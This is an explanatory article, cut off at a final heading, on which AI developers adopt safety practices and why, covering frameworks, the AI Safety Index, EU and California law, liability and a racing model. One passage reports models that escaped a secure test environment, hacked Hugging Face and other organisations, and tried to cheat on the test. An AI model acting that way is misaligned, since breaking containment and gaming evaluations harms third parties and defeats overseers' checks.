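# Which combinations of conditions lead AI developers to adopt safety practices

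## Which AI developers follow which safety practices

An AI developer is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. For most of the technology's history, few laws governed how these companies checked a model before release, and each decided for itself. Some developers now test every major model for dangerous abilities, release it in stages and publish rules for when they would stop. Others in the same market do little of this, or do it without saying so publicly. Why they differ is an open question in AI governance, the study of how companies and governments control the technology. Answering it requires knowing which developers follow which practices, and public pledges and outside scorecards have made that much easier to trace since 2023.

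### Red-teaming, staged release and safety frameworks

Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team the model to see whether it would help someone make known biological or chemical weapons. The experts scored its answers for feasibility and for how much they would add to what a person could already do ("uplift"). Anthropic also tested versions without the usual training to refuse, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the experts found the model strong at pulling together published research, weak at tasks that needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether laboratory steps would work. Anthropic decided that the model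 needed protections at least as strong as those in its existing tier for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge.

Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, to wider groups each time, so that problems show early. The classic example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news, and at first published only a small version with about 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI still releases some models this way, though the reason can differ. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" in 2026 because the US government asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, then opened it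 to the public on July 9. OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release because of its own concerns, so a single explanation for the practice may not fit every case.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a gradual launch has anything to do with safety. On October 6, 2026, the French developer Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, to customers who access it through the company's servers. It promised to publish the weights, the file of learned parameters that lets anyone run and alter a model, by the end of the month. The weights were available to download by October 29, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Mistral described the preview as a model it was still refining, and a company may stagger a launch only because the product isn't finished.

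A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, but most share a basic design: a threshold, a test, and a response if the model crosses the threshold. Meta's framework, for example, describes specific threat scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people carrying out complex laboratory work, and rates a model by how much it would help someone carry them out. Meta says it will stop development if the rating is "critical" and it cannot reduce the risk. When Meta tested its 2026 model Muse Spark without safeguards, it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological threat, and rated the risk "high". It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or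 lower" against thresholds it had written itself, and went ahead.

### The record of adoption

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of a safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. A month later the UK government, preparing for an international summit on AI safety, issued 42 recommended practices and asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies on the same day, October 27. A group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers compared the policies with the government's list and judged that no company met more than 82% of the practices. Their assessment is on the website of LCFI, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge.

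The broadest promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each company without a safety framework agreed to publish one explaining how it measures risk, which severe risks it would find intolerable, and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to set their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more companies joined days before that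 summit, the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai.

In August 2024, three months after developers made their promise in Seoul, the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR's survey of the field, covered three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition covered twelve, adding those from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

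All twelve publishers on METR's list signed the pledge at Seoul or joined it later. Of the other eight signatories, IBM and Samsung published what METR calls similar documents. METR's survey lists nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.ai. By the end of 2025, then, 60% of the 20 signatories had met the pledge to publish, or 70% if IBM and Samsung are counted.

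The pledge doesn't explain all of that, because Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul. Companies that already meant to publish also had little reason not to sign, so the overlap between the lists could mean that signing pushed companies to act, or that companies already willing to act signed.

The twelve documents also vary considerably. All twelve cover safeguards on released models and some form of accountability, but only nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, wrote mostly about harms its customers might face, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Magic and xAI rely on quantitative benchmark scores, while most others do not. Companies may not carry out in practice what they have published.

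Nearly all of these practices were voluntary when developers adopted them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law.

### The spread in 2026

METR's list records which developers have a published framework. The most detailed recent comparison of their wider conduct is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute chose nine companies, mainly for their models' strength on a public leaderboard and their continued investment, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The index therefore omits several companies that have published frameworks, including Microsoft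 and Amazon.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator might be whether outside experts test a model before release, or whether the company has a public whistleblowing policy. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F against absolute standards, each working on domains within their own expertise. They could decide which indicators in a domain mattered most. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with a B worth 3, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0, and averaged them to get a score for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

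| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
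| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored well. The highest score, Anthropic's 2.66, is a C+, and the reviewers faulted even the leaders, partly because four of them had weakened earlier pledges to pause. But the scores vary widely. Three companies scored 2 or above, five scored below 0.9, and Meta fell in between. These groups matter more than the exact ranks because each score averages a handful of personal judgements, so a gap as small as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless.

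Grades vary most in governance, from a B for Anthropic to an F for four companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The next widest range is B- to F, in both safety frameworks and current harms, which includes performance on safety benchmarks, the handling of incidents and military use. Grades vary least in existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that could escape human control, because all nine companies did badly.

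The risk assessment grades reflect differences in what companies report about their main models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all described tests for biological and chemical dangers. All of them except xAI also tested whether the model could do AI research by itself. The institute found no account of either kind of test from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and no details from Z.ai. No company reported a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials are demanding controlled experiments that test whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. Anthropic had run them on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

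Developers that follow one safety practice don't necessarily follow others. xAI has a published safety framework and reports some dangerous-capability tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, yet both have higher overall scores than xAI, largely because xAI failed on current harms, where reviewers cited sexualised images of minors that users made with its chatbot Grok. A study would therefore rank Z.ai above xAI if it measured safety by overall score, but below xAI if it considered only whether each developer had a framework.

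The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the top five in the ranking, and the four that did not answer are the bottom four. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Reviewers can give little credit to a company that discloses little, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency. The low scores are therefore best read as evidence of little *visible* safety work. The reviewers' own views may also have influenced the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

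Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Because Mistral publishes its weights, the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can add whatever safety controls they need. The company also said it was a risk to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

The objection might explain a few of Mistral's lost points, but not its F in five of six domains. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that releases its weights can do little to prevent this. But Mistral also failed in governance and safety frameworks, and a company that releases weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy or a list of the dangers it tests for. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release weights and scored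 somewhat higher.

### Similar companies, different conduct

Differences in companies' circumstances may explain why they behave differently at the extremes, but they work less well as an explanation for companies that resemble each other. Anthropic and xAI are both American, train the same kind of model, compete for some of the same customers and signed the same commitments at Seoul, yet they are two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Cohere and Mistral both sell to businesses from outside the United States, and both signed at Seoul. Only Cohere published a framework, even though Mistral's home market, the European Union, is a leader in AI safety regulation.

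A company's safety ranking can also change while its surroundings stay much the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although neither changed country or left the market. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle, which suggests that conditions inside a company matter as well as those around it.

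When social scientists compare cases like these, the *outcome* is what they want to explain, such as whether a developer has published a safety framework. A *condition* is a feature of a case that may help explain the outcome, such as signing at Seoul or American ownership. A *configuration* is a combination of conditions, each present or absent, for example "signed, and not American-owned".

Take those two conditions and the nine companies in the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all signed and are all American-owned, and all five have a framework. Mistral and Z.ai signed but are not American-owned, and neither has one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are Chinese and did not sign, have none either. So far the pattern is perfect, and American ownership alone would produce it just as well. Then add the rest of METR's list. Cohere, Naver and G42 are Canadian, South Korean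 and Emirati, all three signed, and all three published a framework. They share a configuration with Mistral and Z.ai but not an outcome. Inflection AI spoils the other half of the pattern, being an American signatory that is missing from METR's twelve. Some further condition must be at work, or several. (Signing is a weak condition in any case, since what the companies signed was largely a promise to produce the outcome.)

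Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a systematic method for this sort of comparison that uses set logic to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. Researchers have applied it to the conduct of governments and other kinds of firms, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published QCA of AI developers' safety practices. The exercise with Seoul signatures and American ownership illustrates the vocabulary and is not a finding about why developers publish frameworks.

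## The case that law and outside pressure decide

Safety work takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, including those an attacker might have harmed with the model's help. A company that considered only its own profits would probably do too little of it. On this account, developers adopt safety practices when someone outside the company penalizes them for refusing. That could be a regulator that can impose fines, a court, an insurer, a large customer, or the public after news of an accident.

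The staged releases of 2026 fit this account well. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June, and days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Officials had a large say in when the public got both models. This account explains safety frameworks less well, because several developers published theirs before any law required one.

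### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs). These developers must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how they should do this, and CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released on July 10, 2025, as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects.

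The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For each major release, it then looks for ways the model could cause harm, tests for them, estimates the risk and adds safeguards until the risk is within the limit it set. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also send a report to the Commission's AI Office before the model goes on sale, according to the full text reproduced online in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). If a model is involved in a death, the developer has ten days to report it.

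Developers that sign the Code must also have independent outside experts evaluate their models, unless a model is no riskier than one that has already passed or they search and cannot find anyone qualified. But they have to publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could follow the Code closely and still publish almost nothing.

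The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which is binding. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Signing is meant to be easier. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies expected less scrutiny and smaller fines if they signed.

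The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and remove a model from the EU market. Soares (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

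California's law is narrower but requires more openness. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025).

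California law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The duty to comply may matter more than the duty to publish. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, but now it may also be breaking the law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* adds that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent.

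California's penalties are small compared with the EU's. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible sum for Google or Meta. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. How much pressure a law puts on developers therefore depends partly on how strongly its opponents resisted it.

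### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must meet the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta declined to sign. The table compares signatures with METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, for the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments plus Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

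| Position on the EU Code | On METR's list of frameworks | Not on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | IBM, Mistral |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI | None |
| Not on the list of signatories | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia | 01.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

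Six of the eight full signatories of the Code have a published framework, compared with five of the 13 companies that did not sign. At least five of the six signatories with frameworks had published them before the Code existed. As at Seoul, companies already doing some of what was asked had little reason not to sign, so this illustration is better evidence of which companies sign than of how signing changes what they do.

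### Threats, pledges and lawsuits

A bill can influence companies even if it never becomes law. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the 2025 act, but Newsom vetoed it. Developers had good reason to expect another attempt. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary pledges carry a similar threat, because a company that breaks one risks public anger and then government action. The threat depends on governments and the public continuing to pay attention.

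The best evidence that pledges influence companies comes from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, which companies had accepted at Seoul as their deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Wildeford, writing from the summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Google DeepMind updated its existing one. Five companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks independently, so the deadline very likely affected *when* they published. It is harder to say whether they would have published eventually without it. Several companies that had made the same promise, including Mistral, missed the deadline, and the pledge included no penalty for doing so.

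Companies can also drop their pledges. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

Lawsuits can penalize developers that refuse to adopt safety practices, even without new legislation. In American negligence cases, courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and they often look at what others in the industry do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards therefore already have some legal force. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap and well-known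 safety test could be liable even if its rivals skipped it too.

This pressure should grow as the practice spreads, since each new framework makes a company without one look more careless. But in the growing number of lawsuits that the Future of Life Institute describes, families accuse OpenAI, Google and others of running chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves. Those cases give developers much more reason to change how their chatbots talk to people in distress than to test whether their models could help make a biological weapon. In Europe, plans for a separate law on AI liability collapsed in early 2025.

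### Insurers, auditors and customers

Liability is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Shareholders have no more to fear from a disaster that would bankrupt a developer ten times over than from one that would bankrupt it once. Insurance might help, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its clients, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard.

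Trout thinks insurers could push developers of the most advanced AI towards safety, because these developers are racing for market share and tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. In Trout's view, the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers, ideally owned jointly by them. But Trout considers this unlikely unless governments make insurance compulsory. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from such a rule, so the concession is worth taking seriously. Insurance may come to put pressure on developers, but it explains little of what they have done so far.

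Auditors are in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside assessments relied on public information. When developers shared more, they usually did so under private contracts and could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from, which suggests that big customers do not already insist on them.

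A customer can also press a developer to drop a safety restriction. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Governments also disagree with each other. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, and in July 2026 President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Any study that treats "outside pressure" as a single condition will have to record whether the pressure is for or against safety practices.

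### Incidents, subpoenas and evaluators in 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 seem at first to show outside pressure at work. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were trying to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

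The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

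The incidents could have led to the wider access, since both companies announced the new arrangements within four months after their first disclosures. The timing is much weaker evidence that the subpoenas did. The public learned of them at about the same time as Anthropic's announcement, and a company is unlikely to negotiate that kind of access in a few days. The subpoenas could have influenced Anthropic if they arrived in the summer, but they probably came too late if they arrived in October. The timing fits better for OpenAI, which made its announcement a month after the FTC's confirmation.

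The same dates also fit outside pressure from European law rather than from American investigators. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the EU Code, which already required independent evaluators, and the AI Office began asking developers formal questions in August. But the Code can't explain everything, because it requires outside tests of models, not evaluators with staff-like access to a company.

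Some of the groundwork also predates the incidents. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence collected up to June 3, had already credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. In January, a paper by Brundage and colleagues called for auditors to get "deep, secure access" to developers, and staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to it. A company that finds its models breaking into other people's computers may want more scrutiny for its own sake, whether or not a regulator demands it.

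Records of when the talks with evaluators began would help to separate these explanations, as would a comparison with a developer that had a similar incident but received no subpoena.

Incidents are also an unreliable source of pressure because outsiders can respond only to the ones they hear about. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). If disclosing an incident leads to an investigation, companies may disclose less.

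### Is law necessary or sufficient?

Set logic provides a stricter test than the order of events. A condition is *necessary* if it is present in all or nearly all cases that show the outcome, and *sufficient* if all or nearly all cases that have it show the outcome. If law alone decided which developers adopt safety practices, a legal duty should be both necessary and sufficient, so the developers that adopt them would be the same ones that are under a legal duty.

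Law fails the first half of the test, necessity, at least for the first framework a company publishes. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties began. At least eight of the twelve developers on METR's list had published theirs by the Paris summit in February 2025, and all twelve had done so before California's act took effect.

Law may still affect whether developers expand and keep their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Meta did so despite refusing to sign the Code. A voluntary framework is easy to abandon, but a large developer that abandoned its framework today would be breaking California law. So a legal duty could be necessary to keep frameworks in force, even though developers didn't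 need one to write them.

Being based in a place with strict AI law is not enough to produce strong safety practice. Mistral, a French company, signed the whole Code and still came last in the AI Safety Index.

But Mistral's case is weaker evidence about the law itself. The EU's rules apply to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, so Anthropic and OpenAI face the same duties as Mistral. Duties shared by the best and worst performers cannot explain the difference between them. The index also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, which the Code allows. The case does show that European headquarters, a signature and a duty without penalties were not enough to produce strong publicly visible practice.

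If the EU uses its powers, the next editions of the index will be a better test. In July 2026 only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement, according to Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI. She wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A report quoted in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models.

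The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own choices. The regulations seem to have raised their scores a little. But none of the three has published a safety framework, which suggests that companies under pressure do little more than the law explicitly requires.

### Could developers have been anticipating the law?

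Defenders of the legal explanation can reasonably answer the point about dates by arguing that law may already have been influencing developers in 2023, before any of its duties applied. The EU had been working on the AI Act since 2021, and in the autumn of 2023 the British government was asking leading companies for their safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI could see that regulation was coming. A company in that position might publish a framework to prepare for the rules, to shape them, or to persuade politicians that they weren't needed.

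The later laws resemble the early frameworks, as we would expect if this reply were right, but legislators may have copied the companies. California's act requires developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which implies that the industry already had some. Wildeford describes this as a common path for regulation. American airlines, for example, adopted safety standards voluntarily before the government made them compulsory.

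The reply also needs to be testable. Some new law is nearly always under discussion somewhere, so a claim that developers expected regulation could explain almost any framework. The most direct evidence would be internal documents from 2023, especially board papers or emails, that gave expected regulation as a reason to publish. Without them, a researcher could check whether the developers with the most to lose from the expected rules published first, and whether early frameworks followed the wording of draft laws.

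If the reply is right, developers should also have become less eager to adopt safety practices when the threat of regulation receded. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and the EU dropped its liability proposal in early 2025, yet five companies still published frameworks around the Paris summit. That counts somewhat against the reply, although the AI Act's duties were by then only six months away. The next year is harder to reconcile with the reply, because as enforcement approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or withdrew pledges to pause development unilaterally, and some made any pause depend on what their competitors did.

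## The case that competition decides, and the reply from company conviction

Four leading developers loosened their pause pledges just as legal enforcement came closer. Rivalry explains this better than law does. A developer that spends two extra months testing a model gives its competitors two months to catch up or pull ahead. If customers, investors and researchers go to whoever has the best model, a careful company can lose the market to a careless one, so every company has a reason to be less careful than it would like. On this account, competition limits how careful a developer can be, and good intentions make little difference.

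### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

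Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

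In an example with two teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at a safety level of 0.5. The race now has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.8.

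With five teams, the same cut adds just as much to a team's chance of winning, but the team loses less by it because it had only a 20% chance of winning. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. In general, when no team knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium safety level is µ divided by the product of *e* and the number of teams, capped at 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, worked out from the formulas for three states of knowledge.

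| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity raise the risk. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also raises it, though this is less obvious. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it is unlikely to win by being careful. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the runner-up could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

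Extra teams can instead make the race safer if µ is high, so that skill matters far more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Today's developers can compare their systems on public benchmarks, which puts them closer to the right-hand column than the left. In other ways the model fits them poorly. It has one finish line and one winner, while real developers release a new system every few months and can correct mistakes between releases. Some customers will also pay for a safer product. The model is even less suited to explaining why developers differ, because its teams are identical except for their capability. It can show why a whole industry cuts corners on safety and why a leader might cut fewer, but it can't represent a company that cares more about safety than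 its rivals do.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with version 3.0, which dropped a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if it fell short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. This is close to the reasoning in the racing model, although Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it.

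Anthropic now keeps two lists. One sets out what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining the filters and access controls that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The other sets out measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, including much stronger protection against the theft of model weights, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

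In an appendix that was still part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in July 2026, Anthropic makes two promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay development until it can. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is as advanced as Anthropic, which is the most dangerous situation according to the racing model.

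In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed the political climate and the difficulty of measuring danger, as well as competition. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but longer studies have not shown that the risk is high. Its case for asking governments or other companies to act is therefore weak. Anthropic also doubted that any company acting alone could meet the strictest of its old requirements, and cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Competition still matters here, because a company without rivals could wait until that level became possible.

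The change may also be smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that earlier versions had an escape clause. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower, and now it starts from weaker ones that it promises to raise under certain conditions. It did not remove any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour.

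They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges too, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These companies may have copied Anthropic or responded separately to the same pressure. Either way, competition weakened pledges at companies with very different safety records.

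### The calls for a joint slowdown

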